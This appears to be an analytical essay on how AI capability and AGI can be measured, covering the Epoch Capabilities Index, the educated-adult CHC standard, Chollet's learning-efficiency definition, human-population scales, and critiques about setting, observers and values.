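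They also use "general" differently from most people who discuss artificial general intelligence. In psychology, a general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, and it appears in groups of people at every level of ability. A collection of weak models can have a strong general factor too. The 591 models averaged only 18% on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

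Ilić and Gignac needed results from every model on every test. That is rarely possible over longer periods, because testers stop using old benchmarks once models get nearly everything right, and early models score close to zero on the new ones. Epoch AI deals with this using item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

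$$\text{expected score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI. *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 0.88, and a model two units above it about 0.98. The second unit adds much less than the first, so a benchmark distinguishes poorly between models whose capability is well above its difficulty.

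The slope sets how quickly scores change with capability around a score of 50%. Two of the index's benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

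The equation lets us compare models that have no benchmark in common. In an invented example, model P is tested only on an easy benchmark and model R only on a hard one, and both score 50%. Model Q scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Q's ability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is four units harder. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so R is four units above P.

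In Epoch AI's data for three mathematics benchmarks, LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common. LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, has a score only on GSM8K, where it got 11%. GPT-5 has scores only on the two harder benchmarks, including 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Two other models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K but 1% on the competition problems, and GPT-4o mini got 91% and 7%. Comparing each model's two scores shows how much harder the competition problems are, and so how far GPT-5 is ahead of LLaMA-7B.

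In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance either, so one model in the middle is not enough. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers worked at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

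The scores alone do not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does multiplying capabilities and difficulties by 10 while dividing the slopes by 10. Epoch AI therefore sets two values by hand, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and these determine all the rest. The scale has no maximum, and its zero has no special meaning. (Whether equal steps on it mean equal gains in ability is a separate problem.)

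Exam boards apply item response theory to individual questions, but Epoch AI applies it to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many testers do not publish results for each question. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, just as splitting a task group does in an equal-weights average.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

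The index gives each model a single number, on the assumption that one number is enough. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. That depends on whether benchmarks rank models in similar orders.

Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks, regardless of the gaps between their scores. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in its more detailed account), the median correlation was 0.73. That happens to match the average that Ilić and Gignac found using different tests and a different kind of correlation. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. If coding and mathematics were unrelated skills, the second figure would be much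 lower. Epoch AI's newsletter describes the result as "pointing to a common factor driving AI capabilities".

Epoch AI attaches an important caveat, which is that benchmarks covering a long period tend to have higher correlations. Imagine that in each of three years a developer releases two models, one better at coding and the other better at vision, and that each new pair beats all the older models at both. Within any one year, the coding test and the vision test disagree completely about which model is better. But over all six models, each one's two ranks differ by only one place, and the rank correlation is

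$$1-\frac{6\times 6}{6\times(6^2-1)}\approx 0.83$$

The real data have a similar problem. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. The median of 0.73 is therefore good evidence that newer models are better at nearly everything, but weaker evidence about how two models released in the same month compare, which is the comparison most buyers have to make.

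### What the scale can predict

The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its benchmarks, which is expected because it is calculated from them. A better test is whether it predicts results that did not go into it. Ho and colleagues report the accuracy of these predictions as R², the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average every time.

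In tenfold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the scores at a time and predicts them from the rest, R² was 0.86. This shows that the scale can fill in missing scores for models and benchmarks it already has data on. Ho and colleagues did not leave out a whole benchmark and try to predict its results. The equation could predict only how models would rank on such a benchmark, not their percentages, because the benchmark's difficulty and slope have to be estimated from models' scores on it.

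Ho and colleagues came closest to an outside test when they used capability to predict METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. They picked about 60% of the models at random, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used it to predict the remaining 40%, with an R² of 0.85.

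Single benchmarks mostly predicted time horizons less well. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about 10 models. METR's tasks are mainly about software, yet SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average. Combining many benchmarks seems useful even for predicting work in one field. The caveat about time applies here too, since capability and time horizons have both risen steeply from year to year, and any two things that do so will correlate.

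On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its estimated capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google aim for different strengths, which a second number might capture.

### Current values

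Epoch AI has published scores with 90% intervals. Under its statistical model, each true value has a 90% chance of lying within its interval.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by hand |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by hand |
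| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The index easily separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, but it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-5.5 Pro, because their scores differ by 0.8 points and each has an uncertainty interval about six points wide. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without this ability, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

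The scores have kept climbing. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. More recently, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives 173 as the highest score among 248 models. It lists Opus 4.5 itself at 152, two points higher than in the table. Every new result changes the whole fit, so a model's score can move even if nobody has retested it.

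Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for some fields, on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, which means its results there are what one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, as a measure of a broad capability useful for many tasks, but acknowledges its limits. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Highly specialized models may get low scores even if they are very good in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, may be an example, since it scores 95.6, level with LLaMA-7B, a general model about a fifth of its size. The index also leaves out speed and price, and it shares the faults of its benchmarks, which often lack realism and cover only part of the work people pay for.

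Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, or publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the second problem by running some tests itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of both by comparing recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they had estimated. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the result neither shows nor rules out that developers were gaming the tests.

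In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A score of 173 is 23 points above GPT-5's, but the scale does not mark the level that a job requires.

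## A score against a declared standard

A score can show whether a system has reached a given level only if someone has declared what that level is. People who favour such a standard accept that it rests on human choices, as long as whoever publishes the score states what it is measured against.

Public claims about AI often lack such a standard. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions.

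### The educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much more detailed standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency at them. To turn this definition into a score, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory arranges abilities in three layers. General intelligence, Spearman's *g*, is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering the gist of a story, are at the bottom.

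Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, leaving out physical ones such as movement and touch. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and they define a total of 100 as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
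| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. A typical memory question asks for the name of someone the model "met" the day before.

The standard is a list of described tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system on it using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train their models on the exact questions, but it also lets two graders reach different totals. The examples are all in English. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than they would expect of a college graduate, so the educated adult is partly an ideal.

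More recent scores are hard to find. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its AI scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its 57% is a poor guide to how current models would score.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

A total of 57 does not reveal that one domain scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes how the total is calculated, using a family of averages called generalized means:

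$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score in domain *i*, and *p* sets how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. Lower values of *p* bring the result closer to the weakest score.

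Take an invented system that scores 64 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. For any positive *p*, the formula reduces to 64 × 0.9<sup>1/*p*</sup>:

| *p* | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 57.6 |
| 0.5 | 51.8 |
| 0.25 | 42.0 |
| 0.1 | 22.3 |
| 0 (geometric mean) and below | 0 |

Fourati's final score is the average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The invented system gets 0 for half of that range, so its final score is about 23. Fourati also replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down, which raises the result to about 24. The real GPT-5 also gets 24%, down from an average of 58% in the slightly different version of the scores that Fourati used. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

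These results are very sensitive to scores near zero. Hendrycks and colleagues grade in whole points, so the smallest credit they can give in a domain is 1 point out of 10. If a grader gave the invented system that one point, its ordinary average would rise from 57.6 to 58.6, while its score on Fourati's measure would rise from about 24 to about 52. The value used to replace zeros also matters. Fourati uses a millionth of full marks and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the result would be 0 if zeros were left unchanged and about 31% if they were replaced with a thousandth.

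The boundaries between domains matter just as much. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses the older list of CHC abilities, in which long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. Averaging GPT-5's storage and retrieval scores would give it 20 out of 100 for long-term memory. No domain would then be at zero, and the geometric mean of the nine domains would be 54%.

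Fourati argues for a stricter total because the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. For example, people's reasoning depends on their working memory, and their learning depends on long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point by comparing a mind to an engine, but they still add up the parts. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because how closely the percentages match depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

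Which total is right depends on the work. Suppose the scores are success rates and there are ten equally common kinds of job, each needing a different one of the ten abilities. The ordinary average is then the share of jobs the system completes, which is 57.6% for the invented system. But if every job needs all ten abilities, the system completes none, and the right total is 0. Real work includes both kinds of job, so no single value of *p* suits all of it.

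It is also debatable what counts as making up for a weakness. Developers often work around a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it very long inputs or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and stop working when a task takes weeks. That objection is fair when a workaround fails but weaker when it succeeds. A reasoning model that writes out its steps before answering also uses one strength to support another ability, and nobody marks it down for that. Fourati criticizes averaging but concedes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

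### Efficiency of learning

The educated-adult standard measures what a system can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that this is the wrong thing to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it is at a task.

When a person plays chess well, we can infer some general ability, since nobody is born knowing chess. We cannot infer this for a machine, because its developers can give it skill without general ability, either by building in prior knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Chollet describes a simple program that stores a good action for each of a vast number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored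 one. With enough data it could play almost any video game well, yet it would fail in a situation unlike those it had stored.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is a real example. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

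Chollet's definition can be summarized like this, with the average taken over all the tasks in a chosen range, or scope:

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average of}\;\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system already knows about the task at the start, and experience is what it takes in while practising. Generalization difficulty is how far the final test differs from the practice. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. An ordinary benchmark would show a tie, but Chollet's definition scores the first much higher. The full version measures these quantities by the lengths of programs on a fixed universal machine, so it also depends on which machine is chosen.

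Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet does not want an absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even the fittest person cannot survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concludes that intelligence is always tied to a scope of tasks, that valuing one scope over another is subjective, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can meaningfully test at present.

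Chollet's standard and the educated-adult standard are both explicitly based on humans, but they conflict. Chollet warned against using psychologists' lists of human abilities as a strict template for AI, and wanted tests of general ability to exclude things people learn from experience, such as reading and writing. Under the educated-adult standard, general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

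Efficiency is also much harder to measure than skill, because nobody has a good way to count how much relevant experience a language model gained from its training text. Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is meant to avoid this problem by using unfamiliar puzzles that require only basic notions, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. The score still measures skill at puzzles and does not account for priors or experience. ARC's successor, ARC-AGI-3, is nearly solved in one test setup, but the organization that runs it cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, according to AGI Society.

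A more basic objection is that learning efficiently may be only one part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, raises this objection while accepting efficient learning as a sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably not mind, since he presents his definition as a useful guide for research and says that others may also be valid.

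### Which humans?

A human standard also requires a choice of humans. Specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 2026 the best models had scored well above that. Most people would presumably do far worse than the specialists, so a model that scored 60% would be below human level compared with specialists but above it compared with most people. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often compare AI with whoever is easy to recruit, such as students, collaborators or online workers.

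They propose using the whole world population instead. If a share *p* of all people could complete a task, its level is

$$L=-\log_B p$$

With a base *B* of 10, one person in 10 can do a task at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 3. Romero and colleagues apply this scale separately to 18 dimensions, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge.

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how such a sample would do. They gave each model a test question, a description of the people who had answered it and their success rate, and asked for the success rate in a different population. To check the method, they gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people or people from one country, and had them predict the results of the full sample.

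The method worked well on ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests, where the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the real results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates correlated with the full results at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the ordering of questions by difficulty worse. Even the good results do not show that the models can estimate the abilities of people who were never tested, because each subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict. Romero and colleagues also warn that the models' Western bias could end up in the scale.

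Their calibration is still useful because it shows how misleading an uncalibrated scale can be. The existing scales they started from assumed a base of 10 for every dimension, but they estimated a base of about 5 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, the amount of material a task involves. On those figures, about one person in 130 can do a level 3 knowledge task, but only one in 33,000 can do a level 3 volume task. A system at level 3 in both would be far more exceptional in volume.

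### How far the comparison with length goes

Romero and colleagues argue that measuring AI on a scale built from human results is not circular. We could take the average length of a human foot as a unit, they say, and use it to measure people's feet and anything else. The metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and horsepower was based on the power of horses. Although all these units were chosen by convention, a table's length in metres is not a matter of opinion.

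This defence rebuts the charge that a human standard must be subjective. Once the tasks, test setup, judge and reference population are fixed, whether a system reaches a given level is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish.

Changing the standard of intelligence can reverse the order of two systems, whereas changing from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer. A system with vast knowledge that learns slowly could beat a quick learner on the educated-adult standard and lose to it on Chollet's. Choosing a standard of intelligence also means choosing which quantity to measure, which choosing a unit of length does not. Aguilera Briones argues that these two standards and Google DeepMind's graded levels measure three different quantities.

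Temperature is a closer comparison. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree in between, and for a long time people had no independent way to decide which was right. Physicists eventually defined temperature by a theory that did not depend on any particular liquid. Legg and Hutter hoped to do something similar for intelligence, but their measure depends on the choice of reference machine.

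Different abilities remain different even when they are measured on the same human scale. Very few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, so a pocket calculator would score high on a scale based on how rare an ability is among humans. Romero and colleagues keep their 18 dimensions separate, so the calculator's high score would apply only to arithmetic. Anyone who combined the dimensions into a single score would again have to decide how much strengths can make up for weaknesses.

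Units of length are also useful because nearly everyone has agreed to use the same few. Researchers have not agreed on a standard for AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped write the educated-adult definition, responded to Huang's announcement with a different test, which he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. To pass, a system must succeed at eight or more of ten very different tasks.

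## Capability relative to setting, audience and values

Researchers might still agree on a standard one day. Some critics doubt it because they think ability cannot be separated from its context, so no context-free score could be right. They argue that performance depends on the test setting, that whether people call a performance intelligent depends on who is watching, and that what testers choose to measure depends on what they value.

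Critics often make all three claims together, but each could be true without the others. Suppose one chess program beats another when they have a minute per move and loses to it when they have an hour. Its strength depends on the setting, but not on the audience, since the rules decide who won, or on values, since everyone agrees that winning is the goal. Now suppose a program plays equally well at any speed, and two chess lovers watch it. If one calls it intelligent and the other, who has read its code, calls it a mechanical procedure, the judgment depends only on the audience.

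People who agree about everything else can still choose different models because their values differ. Two employers might accept all the marks for models A and B in the earlier table, and expect the same marks in any test setup. They could still hire different models because one needs the work in group 1 and the other the work in group 3.

### Leon's two interviews

The best-known evidence about setting comes from tests of children. In the 1960s, many American educational psychologists blamed the poor school results of Black children in inner cities on "verbal deprivation". They thought these children heard little language at home and so had little of their own. In *The logic of nonstandard English*, the linguist William Labov (1969) argued that this was a myth. His later article for the *Atlantic*, *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence*, describes two interviews with Leon, an eight-year-old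 in Harlem.

The interviewer, Clarence Robins, had grown up in Harlem and knew the neighbourhood and its boys well. When he asked Leon about fights, Leon mostly answered "Nope", denying that he had ever been in one, hit anybody or been hit. For the next interview, Robins brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor, and used taboo words to show that the boys could say anything into the microphone. Leon and his friend had so much to say that they kept interrupting each other.

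The contrast is striking, but it comes from only one boy. Robins made all four changes at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. The topics changed too, and Leon may have become used to being interviewed. Leon said almost nothing in the first interview even though the interviewer was skilled and came from his own community, so his silence can't be explained by an unskilled interviewer from outside it.

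The second interview shows more about what Leon could do than the first. He could not have talked fluently in the second unless he was able to, but he could have kept quiet in the first for many reasons. In general, success is better evidence of an ability than failure is of its absence, if the tester can rule out help and luck.

Giving everybody the same test does not solve the problem. *Finding out about children's language* (Labov, 2025), a talk from 1971, describes a kindergarten test in which every child got the same questions about the same photograph. One girl, Eunice, met the first requests with silences of three to ten seconds. After more questions, she said "Ball". The testers concluded that the children had too little language to build reading lessons on, and the school bought a programme designed to teach them a new language.

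Labov thought such tests were better suited to comparing children than to finding out what any one child could do. Even the comparison can mislead if the same questions put one child at ease and frighten another.

All of this is consistent with ability being real. Labov assumed that Leon had a verbal capacity when he complained that standard tests would not come "anywhere near measuring Leon's verbal capacity". He was objecting to the tests' validity, and someone who believes in general intelligence could agree with him. The remedy is to test in several settings, including some that bring out the test-taker's best performance.

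### The observer's part

Alan Turing wrote the report *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948, two years before he published the imitation game now known as the Turing test. In it, he argued that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties. People who can explain and predict a thing's behaviour are unlikely to see intelligence in it, so one person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not.

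Turing had tried something like this with a "paper machine", a person who carries out a program using pencil and paper. A weak chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room, who is either a second weak player or the operator of the paper machine. Turing thought the first player might find it hard to tell which. The operator sees the same moves but has much less reason to be impressed, because he can read the rules that produce them.

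In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues from these passages that Turing thought people's responses help determine whether a machine is intelligent, and that its intelligence is therefore not a fact independent of observers. She rejects the philosopher James Moor's view that passing the test is good evidence of something going on inside the machine.

Turing's remark is about when people *regard* behaviour as intelligent, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence itself depends on the observer. What people regard as true can depend on their training even when there is a fact to find. A radiologist sees a fracture on an X-ray where a patient sees grey smudges, but the bone is broken or intact whoever is looking. Turing also gave the properties of the object as much weight as the observer's state of mind.

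In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam argue that intelligence exists only relative to human expectations. In their account, our ancestors survived partly by noticing who had found a clever way to deal with leopards, so people are alert to unexpected solutions. They call such solutions "intelligent" until they are no longer surprised by them. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described the result for AI: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

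Whether people call a chess program or an animal intelligent often depends on the setting in which they see it. Desmond and Haslam describe California ground squirrels that chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, which looks clever. Freezing in the face of danger also usually keeps squirrels alive, but it looks stupid when the danger is a car.

Surprise works less well as an account of intelligence itself. A colleague who solves every problem she is given soon stops surprising anyone, but nobody concludes that she has become less intelligent. Desmond and Haslam also mention jumping spiders that plan a route to their prey and follow it after losing sight of the target. They rightly say that discovering this did not change what the spiders had been doing all along. But this suggests that people had underestimated an intelligence the spiders already had.

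### Who decides which answer is clever?

In a much-repeated story about values in testing, researchers asked Kpelle farmers in Liberia to sort a collection of objects into groups. The farmers grouped them by use, putting a knife with an orange, for example, because the knife cuts the orange. They explained that a wise person would do it this way. When the researchers asked how a fool would do it, the farmers put the foods in one pile and the tools in another, which was the answer the researchers had considered intelligent.

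The story is unconfirmed, so the experiments are safer evidence. Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) studied nonliterate rice farmers aged 18 to 50 who spoke at most a few words of English. In a typical memory test, people learn a list of common objects, then recall as many as they can in any order. American participants tended to recall objects of the same kind together, which helps memory. According to *Studies of memory in culture*, Kpelle participants with less than a sixth-grade education did not group the objects this way and remembered much less.

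Scribner (1974) reports that, at the time, the psychologist Arthur Jensen considered such clustering to be among the clearest signs of conceptual thinking. However, the Kpelle do sort common objects into categories, and they largely agree on the categories. Scribner adds that Cole's team got nonliterate adults to cluster by changing the cues or the instructions. The original test had measured whether people used categories without prompting, rather than whether they had them.

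These results are mainly evidence about setting. *Culture and Memory* (Cole and Gay, 1972) concludes that memory performance depends on many situational factors. The results also bear on values, because somebody had decided that grouping by kind showed a higher form of thought than other ways of organizing a list, and the list itself did not require that decision.

A cleaner example comes from the researcher Carla Cremer, who studies how people apply what they have learned to new cases. Participants see symbols and press keys, left for A, right for B and up for C. They learn to press left and right when A and B appear together. Later they see A and C together for the first time and should press left and up. Some people who had done perfectly in training failed this part.

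Cremer labelled these participants as failures in the study but doubts that they lacked the ability. Nothing in the training established that a new pair had to be the sum of its parts, and the participants may have assumed that it meant something more complicated. The experimenter decided which answer counted as correct. Cremer accepts that this freedom has limits, because an agent that keeps walking into walls will not last long, but thinks the limits are wide.

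Cremer also argues that calling a system intelligent is a value judgment, unlike stating a dog's weight. Testers call a system intelligent because it achieves something they value, and then treat it as valuable because it is intelligent. This reasoning is circular unless someone first decides what is valuable.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find such decisions throughout the definitions of AGI. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, which means that the word both describes and evaluates. Definitions differ on questions that no experiment could settle:

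| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which work counts? | "Most economically valuable work" (OpenAI's charter) | Also things people value for other reasons |
| Does it need a body? | No, physical tasks are left out (Google DeepMind's levels) | Yes, it must make coffee in an unfamiliar home (Steve Wozniak's test) |
| Whose ability counts? | One system working alone | A group, or a whole society |
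| What about goals? | It only has to achieve the goals it has | It also has to judge which goals are worth pursuing |

Even deciding that a weakness is minor involves values. In 2023 two prominent AI researchers declared that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, while admitting that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the two researchers did not explain why these abilities were less important.

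Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that the people who define AGI are mostly those who build it, while those most likely to suffer from it have little say. They argue that publishing the choices would not be enough, because outsiders often lack the expertise to work out what a different choice would have meant. They cite research on the United Nations' climate panel, where 89% of government reviews of a summary for policymakers came from developed countries. They want affected people to take part in the decisions, for example through citizens' assemblies.

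This is a good argument about who should choose the tasks, but it does not make the results a matter of opinion. An assembly could decide that caring for elderly people should count for more than competition mathematics, but it could not decide how well a model does at either. Similarly, people disagree about what health includes, which is another of the thick concepts that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention, but a nurse can still measure a patient's blood pressure.

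The argument is most damaging to benchmarks whose makers present a list of tasks as if it covered everything. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticizes such benchmarks. Adding more tasks does not solve the problem, because nobody has a complete list of tasks from which to work out what fraction a benchmark covers.

Oldenburg and colleagues cite Raji's paper to support the pluralist complaint that current tests miss crucial aspects of intelligence, such as causal reasoning. This complaint is odd for a pluralist because a test can miss part of intelligence only if intelligence has parts that belong together, which is closer to what realists believe.

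### The desert ant

Intelligence pluralism is a bolder view than any of the three claims. Oldenburg and colleagues define it in opposition to realism, which they break down into three beliefs: that a single process makes all intelligent systems intelligent, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists reject all three and think comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

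The dispute matters for forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", for example, because they assume that intelligence can be placed on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that without such a scale, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially.

Oldenburg and colleagues' main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by path integration, keeping track of the distance and direction of every stretch it walks. If it goes 30 metres north and then 40 metres east, it can walk 50 metres straight back to the nest. This works well in a desert with few landmarks, but it would work very badly in a forest, where obstacles block the straight route and landmarks are plentiful. Realists therefore seem to face a dilemma. Either no method is best everywhere, or the best method depends on the context, and both options cast doubt on universality.

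Realists reply that the ant and the forest animal solve the same problem in different ways: both must plan a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that the "problem" exists only in the mind of the scientist who describes it. When Oldenburg and colleagues give this answer, they say that ants merely follow chemical gradients, which contradicts their own account of path integration. That account is hard to state without saying that the ant is trying to get home.

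The dilemma is also less serious than it looks. As Oldenburg and colleagues describe it, realism already allows different systems to be best under different limits on time, memory or energy, and realists can say the same about environments. In an invented example, path integration gets an animal home 90% of the time in deserts and 20% in forests, while navigating by landmarks succeeds 30% and 90% of the time. Path integration has the higher average if deserts get more than about 54% of the weight. But an animal that could use both methods, and knew when to switch, would get home 90% of the time in both places and match or beat each specialist under any weights.

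The ant example shows that some pairs of systems can't be ranked until somebody chooses the weights, but other pairs may still be comparable. Pluralists could object that the versatile animal would need a bigger brain and more food. That is true, but the comparison can include those requirements too.

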